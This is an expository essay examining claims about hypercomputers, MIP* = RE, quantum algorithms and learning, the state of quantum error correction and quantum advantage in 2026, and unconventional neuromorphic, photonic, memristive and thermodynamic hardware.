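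Other quantum proposals have related problems. Adamyan, Calude and Pavlov (2018), in *Transcending the Limits of Turing Computability*, imagine infinitely many stacks of coins, at most one of which contains false coins. The coins in stack i are false if a program halts at step i. A mathematical "device" examines all the stacks at once for a time calculated beforehand. If it clicks, the program certainly halts. If it doesn't click, the program probably runs forever, but the probability depends on how likely that seemed before the test. The device also needs a random input with infinitely many components, and sampling them all would be an infinite task.

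### The case for hypercomputers

Syropoulos (2008), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, argues that hypercomputers are physically plausible. He points out, correctly, that Turing's results apply to Turing machines and that nobody has proved that other devices can't do more. He thinks that the black-hole scheme contradicts no known law, and that Kieu's algorithm doesn't either, because Kieu has answered Smith's objections. In response to the worry that time might come in tiny indivisible units, he cites observations of distant light and an argument by Németi and Gyula Dávid that the black-hole scheme would work anyway. Their argument is reasonable, because the orbiting computer never needs to perform a step faster than usual.

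Syropoulos also offers examples that don't need black holes. In 1965, Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold independently described trial-and-error machines, which print a series of guesses, the last of which is right. Syropoulos considers these machines feasible, and an ordinary computer can print the guesses. But that only makes the halting problem limit computable. A user generally can't tell whether the latest guess is the last one, so it isn't safe to act on.

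His other example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Checking every case would take forever, so Syropoulos regards the proof as the computation of something noncomputable. But a Turing machine doesn't have to check every case either. It can search through proofs, as Wiles did, though less cleverly. The halting problem is uncomputable because a single program would have to answer infinitely many questions. For any one yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

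Syropoulos's strongest point is that physics hasn't proved hypercomputers impossible. This is still true, because the recent arguments about black holes depend heavily on conjectures. But a scheme can be consistent with one theory and still conflict with another that applies to the same object. For example, the black-hole computer looked plausible in general relativity because that theory doesn't include Hawking radiation.

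### The claim that the universe is not an algorithm

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that reality goes beyond computation even without a special device. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem implies that it can't prove some true statements in its own language. Alfred Tarski's theorem adds that the system can't define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin's theorem sets a level of complexity that the system can't prove anything exceeds. They conclude that a complete theory also needs a non-algorithmic part, which they call an external truth predicate, and that our universe can't be a simulation, since any simulation follows an algorithm.

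In *Provability vs. Execution* (December 2025), Redden replied that they had confused what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These cells can form a universal computer, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But any laptop can calculate the next step, because doing so doesn't require deciding whether the pattern will settle down.

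Redden's example defeats the argument about simulation. A formal theory of the Game of Life with arithmetic is subject to all three theorems, yet computers can simulate the Game of Life. Faizal and colleagues also mention undecidable properties of quantum materials, but these mostly concern infinite systems or unlimited time. They need to show that there is a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an uncomputable question, and they haven't done so.

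Their external truth predicate doesn't supply such a process. By definition, it certifies truths that no algorithm can list, much as an uncomputable weight contains the answers to halting questions. They suggest that it acts in nature through the collapse of quantum states, and they appeal to the Lucas–Penrose argument about mathematicians. But they propose no experiment that would distinguish a collapse governed by uncomputable truths from an ordinary random one.

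The distinction in Redden's reply shows only that incompleteness leaves open whether the universe is computable. He also says that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", but this doesn't settle the question, because the physical version of that thesis is what is in dispute.

### How to recognise a hypercomputer

Suppose somebody sells a box that is claimed to solve the halting problem. A customer enters a program, and a light turns green for "halts" or red for "never halts". The customer can confirm a correct green light by running the program until it halts, but no run, however long, can confirm a red one.

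She can sometimes do better with a proof. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that only prints the whole numbers in order never halts. But an ordinary program can also search for proofs of this kind, so the box's answers in these cases are no evidence that it can do more than a Turing machine. The most convincing cases would be those in which she cannot check a red light.

Collecting more answers doesn't help either, because, as Davis pointed out, any finite record fits some computable function. A table of the box's first million answers would be a poor explanation if the box then answered a million new questions correctly, but a very fast prover that guesses "never halts" when it finds no proof might explain both sets of answers. To show that the box was only such a prover, someone would have to find a program that runs for longer than the prover has searched and then halts.

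Unpredictable output isn't a sign of hypercomputation either. An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable, but no one knows of a question they could answer by reading the results, or by reading the digits of an ordinary spring's stiffness.

The best evidence would probably come from a physical theory. People trust a calculator on sums that nobody has checked because they know how it works. Similarly, if a theory predicted that the box could complete an infinite computation, and all its other predictions had proved correct when tested, scientists could reasonably believe the red lights even though they couldn't check them one by one. They would still be assuming that the theory remains correct at energies, distances or precisions they hadn't tested.

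### Questioning two entangled provers

Even a hypercomputer's claim that a program halts can be impossible to check in practice by running the program. If the program halts after 10^90 steps, nobody could run it long enough to see it stop. Complexity theorists have studied how a verifier with little computing power can check such a claim by questioning a much more powerful prover that may be lying.

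A simple example uses two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points would make them the same. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels, and asks which it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and will then be wrong half the time. A prover who is guessing has less than a one in a million chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row. With a single prover, a polynomial-time verifier can check answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. If there are two provers who can't talk to each other, the verifier can compare their answers and check the problems in NEXP, which is probably a much larger class.

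In *MIP* = RE*, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) let the two provers share entanglement, a quantum link that correlates the results of their measurements but can't carry messages. The verifier can use this link to set harder tests, though it might also seem to help the provers cheat. In CHSH, a well-known two-player game, entanglement raises the highest possible win rate from 75 percent to about 85 percent. The verifier can therefore use a high enough score to infer something about the quantum system that the players share.

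"MIP* = RE" proves that two classes of problems are the same. MIP* contains the problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" by questioning entangled provers. RE contains those for which a Turing machine can confirm every "yes" in finite time, and the halting problem is among its hardest members. Given any program, the verifier can quickly construct a game with one question for each prover. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that wins every time. If it runs forever, no strategy with this kind of entanglement wins more than half the time. So 20 wins in a row would convince the verifier that the program halts, even if it takes 10^90 steps.

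The proof works by compression. It is easy to make a game that the provers can win if a program halts within n steps. Ji and colleagues give a procedure that turns a family of such games into another that tests for halting within 2^n steps, with about the same work for the verifier. Applying the procedure again raises the limit to 2^(2^n) steps. They then construct a game that refers to its own compressed version, which covers every finite number of steps without endless repetition. The verifier's work stays small only because the provers do an enormous amount, using entanglement that grows with the program's running time.

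*The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) slightly overstates the result when it says that provers can convince a verifier "whether or not" a program halts. The provers can't win reliably if the program runs forever, but even if it halts, they might lose because they are incompetent, dishonest or short of entanglement. Losing therefore doesn't confirm that the program never halts, and that claim remains as hard to check as before.

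Winning doesn't show that the provers are hypercomputers, either. If a program halts, an ordinary computer can discover this by running it and then work out a winning strategy. The provers need a great deal of time and entanglement, but they don't have to compute anything uncomputable. The verifier must also be sure that the provers can't communicate during the game, since communication could let them coordinate false answers.

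A different kind of entanglement might make it possible to confirm a red light. In the usual model, each prover has a separate quantum system, and the two systems are entangled. In the commuting-operator model, both provers act on one system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two models agree for finite systems but can differ for infinite ones. Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco = coRE* that a verifier in the commuting-operator model can check exactly the problems for which a Turing machine can confirm every "no". One such problem is whether a program runs forever.

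If nature allowed the full range of commuting-operator strategies, two provers could therefore give a weak verifier strong statistical evidence that a program never halts. But they could also win some of Ji and colleagues' games for programs that never halt, so those games would no longer be reliable tests of halting. An experiment could in principle tell the two models apart, because there is a game that provers with the full range of strategies can always win and provers without it win less than half the time. According to Lin, however, the game's question and answer sets have around 10^20 elements, which makes it impractical. Lin also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every game, whether the best score is the same under both models or differs by some fixed amount, so there is no general method for finding a smaller game that tells them apart.

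## Quantum computers

Kieu's proposal relied on a system with infinitely many states. The quantum computers built in laboratories have a finite number of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and a Turing machine can simulate them. Quantum computers may still solve some problems far faster, and in certain experiments researchers can use them to learn things that would otherwise take more measurements than anyone could make.

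### Tracking the amplitudes

The state of one qubit consists of two numbers called amplitudes, a for the value 0 and b for the value 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. The state of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2^n strings of n bits, and each step of a quantum program, called a gate, mixes these amplitudes according to a fixed rule.

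One common gate, the Hadamard gate, turns the pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). A qubit that starts as a definite 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). After one Hadamard gate they are (1/√2, 1/√2), so a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal chances. But if the unmeasured qubit goes through a second Hadamard gate, its amplitudes return to (1, 0) and the result is certainly 0. The two routes to a 1 have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. By contrast, a second coin toss can't undo the randomness of the first. Quantum algorithms get their speed by making the routes to wrong answers cancel.

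A Turing machine can simulate all this by writing down the 2^n amplitudes, updating them at each gate, and squaring them at the end. Rounding isn't a serious obstacle, because the errors at worst add up from gate to gate. For 50 qubits the list has about 10^15 entries and fills some 18 million gigabytes. For 300 qubits it has far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, but a Turing machine never runs out of tape. A quantum computer therefore decides nothing undecidable. (A gate with an uncomputable setting could contain a table of answers, as an uncomputable weight could in a neural network, and the same objections apply.)

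The simulation needs much less memory if it doesn't store the whole list. The amplitude of any outcome is the sum of the contributions from all the routes that lead to it, where a route specifies one string of bits after each gate. A program can calculate one route's contribution, add it to a running total, and erase its working before starting the next. This may take exponentially long, but it doesn't need much more memory than a single route does, which is why BQP lies inside PSPACE.

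### Factoring and simulating matter

Brute force doesn't work on a quantum computer, as Aaronson explains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, although many popular articles give the impression that the machine tries every answer at once. The machine can easily give all 2^n candidate answers equal amplitudes, but a measurement then produces one of them at random. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits of information from n qubits. To do better than guessing, an algorithm has to use some structure in the problem to make the wrong answers cancel.

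Factoring has a structure that a quantum computer can exploit. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. The same method usually works for larger numbers, but the repeating pattern may be extremely long. Shor's algorithm finds its length by making every amplitude cancel except those that fit the repetition, and the number of gates it needs grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

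People usually call this gain exponential, although the best known conventional method takes time that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than 2^n. Nobody has proved that a fast conventional method is impossible, and such a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE.

The other large gain is in simulating quantum matter. A conventional program simulating n interacting magnetic atoms may have to track 2^n amplitudes. A quantum computer can use one qubit for each atom and imitate their behaviour in many short steps, applying the interaction between one pair of neighbours at a time. The number of gates grows polynomially with the number of atoms and the length of time simulated. The gain is again relative to the best known conventional methods, which work well for many materials.

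People disagree about how much this would help chemistry, and the answer may depend on the molecule. In a comment on Aaronson's July 2026 blog post *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a reader named Vladimir pointed out that chemists often want a molecule's lowest-energy state, not its behaviour over time. No known quantum algorithm can efficiently find that state in general without a good first guess. He added that a more exact energy is useful only if it changes which catalyst looks best. Aaronson replied that chemists he trusts do care about behaviour over time, such as reaction rates, and expect to find good enough first guesses for many molecules.

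### Searching without clues

Suppose a program can test whether an option is correct, and only one of N options passes. If the test gives no hint about where to look, a conventional computer has to try about half of them on average. Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs only about √N tests.

Every option starts with an amplitude of 1/√N. In each round, the algorithm flips the sign of the correct option's amplitude, then reflects every amplitude about the average. This raises the correct amplitude by roughly 2/√N in the early rounds. After about (π/4)√N rounds, the correct amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer.

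At one microsecond per test, a quantum computer that needs √N tests to search N options would search 2^80 options in 2^40 microseconds, or about 13 days. A conventional computer working at the same speed could need 38 billion years. But searching 2^128 options would take the quantum computer 2^64 microseconds, or more than 500,000 years. The factor of π/4 shortens both quantum times by about a fifth. Dividing the options among a million machines makes a conventional search a million times faster but a quantum search only a thousand times faster, because the quantum search time is proportional to the square root of the number of options each machine searches.

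Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that for a random oracle, which gives no clues beyond its answers, a quantum computer needs time of at least the order of 2^(n/2) to solve all the search problems in NP with n-bit answers. Grover's algorithm matches that bound, so no other algorithm can do much better in this setting.

To see why the bound holds, suppose a search algorithm makes T queries to a test that no option passes. The squared amplitude of each query is spread over N options, so some option receives a total of at most T/N over the whole run. If the test is changed so that this one option passes, the computer's final state can change by only about T/√N. The algorithm therefore has little chance of detecting the change until T is comparable to √N.

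The bound on unstructured search leaves open whether quantum computers can solve NP problems quickly, because real problems come with more information than a yes or no for each guess. *Theory of quantum computation* reports a widespread belief that the hardest problems in NP are about as hard as unstructured search. If so, a quantum computer would need the square root of an exponential time to solve them, which is still exponential.

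### Learning from ordinary data

A learner can be short of time or short of examples, and a quantum computer might help with either.

Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf settled much of the question about examples in 2017. They let the learner receive quantum examples, each of which is a superposition of all the possible inputs with their correct labels. The learner has to find a rule that makes errors on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, and may fail completely with probability δ. Whether the examples are ordinary or quantum, the number needed in the worst case is of the order of

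(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Quantum examples can therefore save at most a constant factor if the learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs. They can help more when the learner knows the distribution. For instance, if all n-bit inputs are equally likely and the label says whether a secret selection of the bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, a handful of quantum examples reveals the selection, while ordinary examples have to number about n.

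Claims that quantum computers save time have a mixed record. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that seemed exponentially faster than any conventional one. Two years later Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm that is slower by only a polynomial factor. The quantum algorithm assumes that customers' ratings are already stored in a form that a quantum computer can quickly load as amplitudes. Tang noticed that the same storage lets a conventional computer pick ratings at random, with larger ones more likely. If customers' tastes follow a small number of patterns, a modest sample is enough to make a good recommendation. Others soon used the method to find conventional counterparts to several more quantum learning algorithms.

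Some speed-ups have survived. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme constructed a classification task with non-quantum data that a quantum computer learns exponentially faster than a conventional one, if a problem closely related to factoring is hard for conventional computers. But they built the data around that problem, so the result is weak evidence of a similar speed-up for photographs or text.

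### Learning from quantum experiments

The strongest results on quantum learning are about data that start out quantum. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) compares two laboratories that study the same unknown n-qubit state. Each run of an experiment produces one copy of the state. The conventional laboratory measures every copy separately and gives the results to an ordinary computer. The other stores copies in a quantum memory and can measure several together.

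In one task, the learner finishes all its measurements before it finds out which property to predict, out of an exponentially large set. To predict the absolute value of a single property, the conventional laboratory needs at least on the order of 2^n copies of an n-qubit state, or about 10^30 for 100 qubits, while the quantum laboratory needs only a constant number.

Two copies help because many of the possible properties are incompatible under the uncertainty principle, so measuring one on a single copy disturbs the others. Each property corresponds to an operator, and for an incompatible pair P and Q, applying them in one order gives minus the result of applying them in the other. With P and Q each applied to both copies, the minus sign appears twice and cancels. The two-copy versions of these properties are therefore all compatible, and one joint measurement gives some information about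 every property. It does not reveal their signs, which is why the task requires only their sizes.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Google's Sycamore processor with up to 40 qubits, enough for two copies of a 20-qubit state. They trained a neural network on simulated measurements of systems with fewer than eight qubits, then gave it real measurements of systems with eight to 20 qubits. The network had to determine which of two properties was larger. Although the processor was noisy, the network reached 70 percent accuracy with far fewer runs than the proven minimum for any conventional strategy.

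This gain differs in kind from faster factoring because a quantum memory lets a laboratory measure better rather than compute faster. The conventional laboratory faces an information limit because its measurements don't contain the answer. The theorem holds however much computing the laboratory does afterwards, so even a halting oracle wouldn't help. This is also why conventional algorithms like Tang's don't remove the advantage. They can quickly find the main component of a huge table of numbers if they can look up any entry very precisely, but when the table describes an unknown quantum state, measuring its entries that precisely takes an exponential number of experiments.

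The gain is narrow so far. Sycamore made the "unknown" states itself, and a useful version would need a sensor that passes quantum states from the outside world into a memory without spoiling them. The theorem also doesn't cover learning from weather records, which are ordinary numbers before any computer receives them. Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) proves that a noisy quantum device can still beat a perfect conventional experiment, even when the experimenter doesn't know the device's faults in advance. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026) introduces a method for calculating the largest advantage a given quantum resource could bring to a sensing task and designing the experiment that achieves it.

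### Error correction in late 2026

Heat, vibration and imperfect control disturb qubits, so a long calculation without error correction almost always fails. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over several physical qubits. The computer repeatedly measures whether groups of physical qubits are still consistent with each other, without measuring the information itself, and a conventional program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred.

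Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so this helps only if the physical error rate p is below some threshold p_th. In that case the logical error rate falls roughly as

(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2),

where d, the code's distance, is a measure of how much redundancy it has. Each time d goes up by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of p_th/p.

The best measured result comes from Quantinuum, a company that uses charged barium atoms as qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit on the company's 98-qubit Helios machine for 20 rounds of error checking at a time.

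| Distance | Physical qubits used | Runs | Failed runs | Logical errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 in a million |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 in a million |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

Each step divided the error rate by about 12. The last figure is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be three or nine in a million. According to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, the error rate of Google's Willow chip had been 772 in a million in comparable tests. But superconducting machines like Willow run much faster than those that use trapped atoms.

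Keeping a qubit intact is easier than computing with it. When Lavasani and colleagues applied gates to pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, they measured about 70 errors per million gates. Those gates all belong to the Clifford group, which a conventional computer can simulate efficiently, so a useful quantum computer needs other gates too. They also decoded the data after the experiment, although two of their neural-network decoders ran fast enough to keep up with the machine. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech told New Scientist that the result was impressive but that it remains to be seen whether errors stay so rare in more complex operations (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*, 2026).

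Other codes trade some reliability for compactness. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports storing two logical qubits in 20 physical ones on Helios, with about 46 errors per million rounds for each logical qubit. IBM's superconducting chips store logical qubits less reliably. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports an error rate below 1 percent per round, and it also reports linking pairs of logical qubits with a fidelity (a measure of closeness to the intended state) above 93 percent.

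Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits, roughly 300 times as many as Helios has, could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion if the improvement with distance continues. The US Energy Department wants 100 logical qubits to perform 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) reports that IBM's best result so far is 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. Factoring would require still more physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take somewhat less than a million noisy qubits and about a week.

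### Has anyone shown a quantum advantage?

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does something in practice that no conventional computer can do in a reasonable time. Most claims of it rely on random circuit sampling. The quantum computer applies a random series of gates, then measures its qubits to produce a string of bits. To match it, a conventional computer must produce strings with the same probabilities. The strings have no practical use, but laboratories choose the task because it is hard to simulate on a conventional computer and fairly easy to run on a quantum one.

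Claims that a computation is intractable for classical computers can be wrong. On 30 July 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it had finished such a computation with 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, reproduced it in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors. IBM had arranged the qubits in a line with two open ends, and their simulation used this layout to reduce the memory needed for its largest step to 1/256 of IBM's estimate. The simulation also confirmed that the quantum computer had been about as accurate as IBM thought.

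IBM's team then joined the line into a ring and published a new version with the three researchers who had simulated the old one. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) start with a 64-qubit circuit made only of Clifford gates, so they can check its output. They then add 314 T gates, a harder type, in places where these don't interfere with the error checks. This lets them infer that the final state has a fidelity of at least 0.349, under certain assumptions about the noise in the device. The checks detect errors but don't correct them, so the team discards any run that fails, and only about one run in 2,600 passes. Martiel and colleagues accept that they can't keep discarding runs this way indefinitely as circuits grow. Manabe and colleagues judge the new circuit out of practical reach of the exact methods they considered, though other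 methods might still simulate it.

In a 2026 preprint, *The NISQ Trap*, the philosopher Amit Hagar argues that every leading demonstration on noisy machines, with one exception, has turned out within 18 months to be open to conventional methods in some way. Aaronson disagrees, and thinks random circuits of about 100 qubits, which Google and Quantinuum have both run, are clearly beyond any current conventional method. Hagar cites a theorem that noisy circuits become easy to simulate if certain correlations decay fast enough. Aaronson answers that the machines' test scores show they aren't noisy enough for that. Hagar replies that nobody can calculate the scores directly at this size, so they too depend on extrapolation and on a model of the noise.

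Aaronson has the better case about the largest circuits, since nobody has simulated them, but Hagar is right that the evidence is indirect. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* explains that the tests a conventional computer can check need quantum machines almost as large as factoring does, so current machines can run only tests that can't be checked. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) later claimed another advantage in sampling, with 61 qubits.

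Physics simulations may avoid the problem of checking results, because their output is a number that a second machine or a laboratory experiment can check. Aaronson's candidates are a Google experiment on how disturbances spread through a quantum system (Hagar's one exception) and simulations of electrons moving on a two-dimensional grid. He says that for some quantities the best estimates now apparently come from quantum computers. In July 2026 the trade publication Quantum Computing Report listed a simulation of magnetism on 74 IBM qubits that its developers had cross-checked on a Quantinuum machine. These are modest predictions about idealised materials, and Aaronson grants that quantum computers have no commercial use yet.

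### Quantum computers and superintelligence

Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* that quantum computers "cannot contribute" to artificial superintelligence, meaning an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. People have long tied superintelligence to growth in computing power, and some expect quantum computers to bring it about by overcoming the limits of conventional machines. Grabowska and Gunia reason that quantum computers can't perform hypercomputation, because physics restricts how much information fits in a finite space and Holevo's theorem restricts how much anyone can read out of a quantum state.

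The paper is right about hypercomputation, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Graphics processors can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't, yet their speed has contributed a great deal to artificial intelligence. The paper's abstract makes the weaker and more defensible claim that superintelligence won't come "solely" from quantum technologies.

Grabowska and Gunia confuse problems that a computer can't solve at all with problems that it can't solve quickly. Quantum supremacy, an older name for quantum advantage, requires only a large enough gain in speed, which random circuit sampling has probably achieved already. They find it infeasible because they treat it as if it required solving problems that no Turing machine can solve. They also write that before Shor nobody could factor whole numbers in finite time, although trying every possible divisor always works eventually.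 They say that BQP doesn't overlap with NP, but both classes contain factoring and all of P. Researchers conjecture that some NP problems lie outside BQP. Holevo's theorem, which limits how many bits can be read out of a quantum system, is also less relevant than they suggest. The factors of a number take few bits to write down, so this limit doesn't make them hard to find.

Quantum algorithms can give an agent that learns by trial and error a quadratic speed-up in choosing its next action, but the agent still has to act and see what happens. If a robot needs a million attempts that last ten seconds each, learning takes about 116 days, whatever processor it uses. An agent that practises in a simulation is an exception, because a quantum computer might run the simulation faster.

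The hardware forecasts they cited in 2024 are out of date. Those forecasts were for at least 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one, and Quantinuum now projects about 300. This makes a large quantum computer more likely but doesn't give it any new use in AI. The best-supported gains are in factoring, quantum simulation and quantum measurement, and any contribution they make to AI would probably be indirect, for example through better materials for chips.

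Spiropulu and Neven (2026) write that if quantum processes give rise to consciousness and free will, then only "Quantum AI" could expand human consciousness. Grabowska and Gunia had already given two reasons to doubt that premise. The brain is warm and wet, which should destroy delicate quantum states almost at once, and people are bad at factoring large numbers, which quantum computers should be good at.

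## Neuromorphic, photonic, memristive and thermodynamic hardware

A conventional chip stores numbers in one place and does arithmetic on them in another, so it uses much of its time and energy moving them back and forth. Most unconventional machines, apart from quantum computers, try to avoid this movement by using a physical process to do the arithmetic where the numbers already are, though some of their inventors make much larger claims for them.

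### Arithmetic with resistors, light and spikes

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying tables of weights by lists of inputs. A memristor can hold one weight. It is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has already flowed through it, and some kinds keep their resistance when the power is off. Leon Chua described the idea in 1971, and HP Labs announced a working device in 2008, according to *A Survey and Discussion of Memcomputing Machines* (Saunders, 2017).

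In a memristor array, input wires cross output wires, with a memristor at every crossing. A voltage x_m on input wire m drives a current w_nm x_m through the memristor that joins it to output wire n, where w_nm is the memristor's conductance. The currents on each output wire add up, so the total is

I_n = Σ_m w_nm x_m.

An array with 1,000 row wires and 1,000 column wires does a million multiplications at once without moving any weights. The results are only as precise as the conductances, and converting the results to digital form takes energy.

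A team led by the University of Cambridge reported a low-energy hafnium oxide memristor in *Science Advances* in 2026. The university's *Brain‑inspired materials for ultra‑efficient AI* suggests that the device could dramatically cut the energy AI hardware uses, but this extrapolates from one component to a whole system. Babak Bakhit, who led the work, is more cautious in the university's *New computer chip material inspired by the human brain*, where he says it is early days and the team still has to solve a temperature problem.

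Light can do the same sum, as in the optical network of Younger and colleagues, where mirrors set the weights and detectors added the weighted signals. The light crosses the device almost instantly, but the lasers, detectors and converters use power. A table with N rows and N columns needs about 2N conversions for N² multiplications, so a table with 1,000 of each needs about 2,000 conversions for a million multiplications. Using light therefore helps most with large tables and may not help at all with small ones.

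Spiking chips, the best-known neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware, save energy by staying idle most of the time. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends out its own when the total passes a threshold. If 2 percent of the neurons fire in a given time step, the chip does about 2 percent as many additions as a conventional network of the same size. This works better for processing video of an empty corridor, where little changes, than for running a network in which nearly every number matters at every step.

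*Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (2021) proves that a simple model of spiking hardware can compute anything a Turing machine can. The proof gives no reason to think that spiking hardware can compute anything more.

### Sampling from thermal noise

Most chips spend energy suppressing noise, while a thermodynamic computer uses it. Suppose a circuit has n voltages v_1, ..., v_n and stores the energy

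E = ½ Σ_ij A_ij v_i v_j,

where the table A depends on how the engineer connects the parts. Heat makes the voltages fluctuate, and at temperature T the circuit visits each combination of voltages with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The average of v_i v_j is then kT times the corresponding entry of A's inverse. One can therefore invert a matrix by building the circuit, waiting for it to settle, and measuring how its voltages vary together.

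For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The negative entries mean that when one voltage is high, the other tends to be low. Averages of random readings converge slowly, so an accuracy of about 1 percent takes about 10,000 independent readings. A conventional computer can already invert an n-by-n matrix in polynomial time, using about n³ steps. The circuit is better suited to programs that need random samples anyway, such as those that estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

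### Simulating a noisy device

An ordinary computer can simulate any of these machines. For example, a device might have 1,000 components, each with one voltage, and enough noise to hide any difference smaller than one part in a thousand. A program can store each voltage to a few more digits than that and simulate the device in short time steps. At each step it calculates how every component affects every other, which takes about a million operations, and adds a random number to each voltage to represent the noise. If the device runs for a microsecond and the program divides this into 10,000 steps, the simulation takes about 10^10 operations.

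A processor that does 10^10 operations a second would need one second, a million times longer than the device takes. But with ten times as many parts and the same number of time steps, the simulation needs only 100 times as many operations, so the overhead grows polynomially. The program produces outcomes with nearly the same probabilities as the device. It doesn't reproduce any particular run, because noise makes every run different, and a second copy of the device wouldn't either.

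This argument assumes that the device obeys known, computable equations, that it makes no essential use of large-scale quantum entanglement, and that the number of parts, their energy, their speed and the precision they need do not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These assumptions hold for every machine in this section as built so far, but the claim that they hold for all non-quantum hardware is a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which has not been proved.

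Massive parallelism doesn't get around the argument, because even an unlimited supply of processors can't make a single computation exponentially faster. *A review of "Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources"* (Markov, 2014) cites a 1988 result by David Fisher about processors of limited size and communication speed. In T steps, only processors within a distance proportional to T can send signals to the place where the answer appears. In three-dimensional space there are at most about T³ of these, and together they do only about T⁴ operations.

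### Circuits that learn while they run

In 2025 "Super-Turing" acquired a second meaning. Lee, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *HfZrO-based synaptic resistor circuit for a Super-Turing intelligent system*, write that the key to Super-Turing computing "is to be able to adjust weights in real time during inference", meaning while the network is in use. Siegelmann's networks were super-Turing because they could compute functions that no Turing machine can. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier theoretical models did not address learning and inference at the same time.

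Their device, a synaptic resistor or "synstor", resembles a memristor but responds to two signals. A pulse on the input wire alone produces a current and leaves the conductance unchanged. When pulses arrive on the input and output wires together, the voltage falls across a ferroelectric layer instead, and this changes the conductance. The circuit can therefore multiply by its weights W while adjusting them by the rule

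dW/dt = α z ⊗ x,

which means that each weight changes in proportion to the product of the pulses on its two wires.

Lee and colleagues connected a synstor circuit to a simulated drone, which had to reach a target in mountains with trees and changing wind. They compared the circuit with human beginners and with an artificial neural network that ran on a computer and learned between flights.

| | Synstor circuit | Humans | Neural network on a computer |
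|---|---|---|---|
| Average learning time, in easier conditions | 4.4 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 127,568 seconds |
| Flights that reached the target through trees and wind | 100 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Power | 158 nanowatts | not estimated | 6.3 watts |

The power figures differ by a factor of about 40 million. But the computer ran a different learning method, a form of reinforcement learning too slow to use in flight, so the experiment compares two algorithms as well as two kinds of hardware. A computer could also run the synstor rule. An eight-by-eight synstor array, like the one the team fabricated, has 64 weights. Updating them 1,000 times a second takes on the order of 100,000 operations a second, which a cheap microcontroller can do. If the microcontroller drew one milliwatt, the synstor circuit would still use about 6,000 times less power, which is a large saving and a fairer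 estimate of the hardware's contribution.

The same point answers the claim that computers can only run algorithms that cannot be modified during operation. The synstor circuit's weights change by a fixed rule, and a Turing machine can run that rule along with the network.

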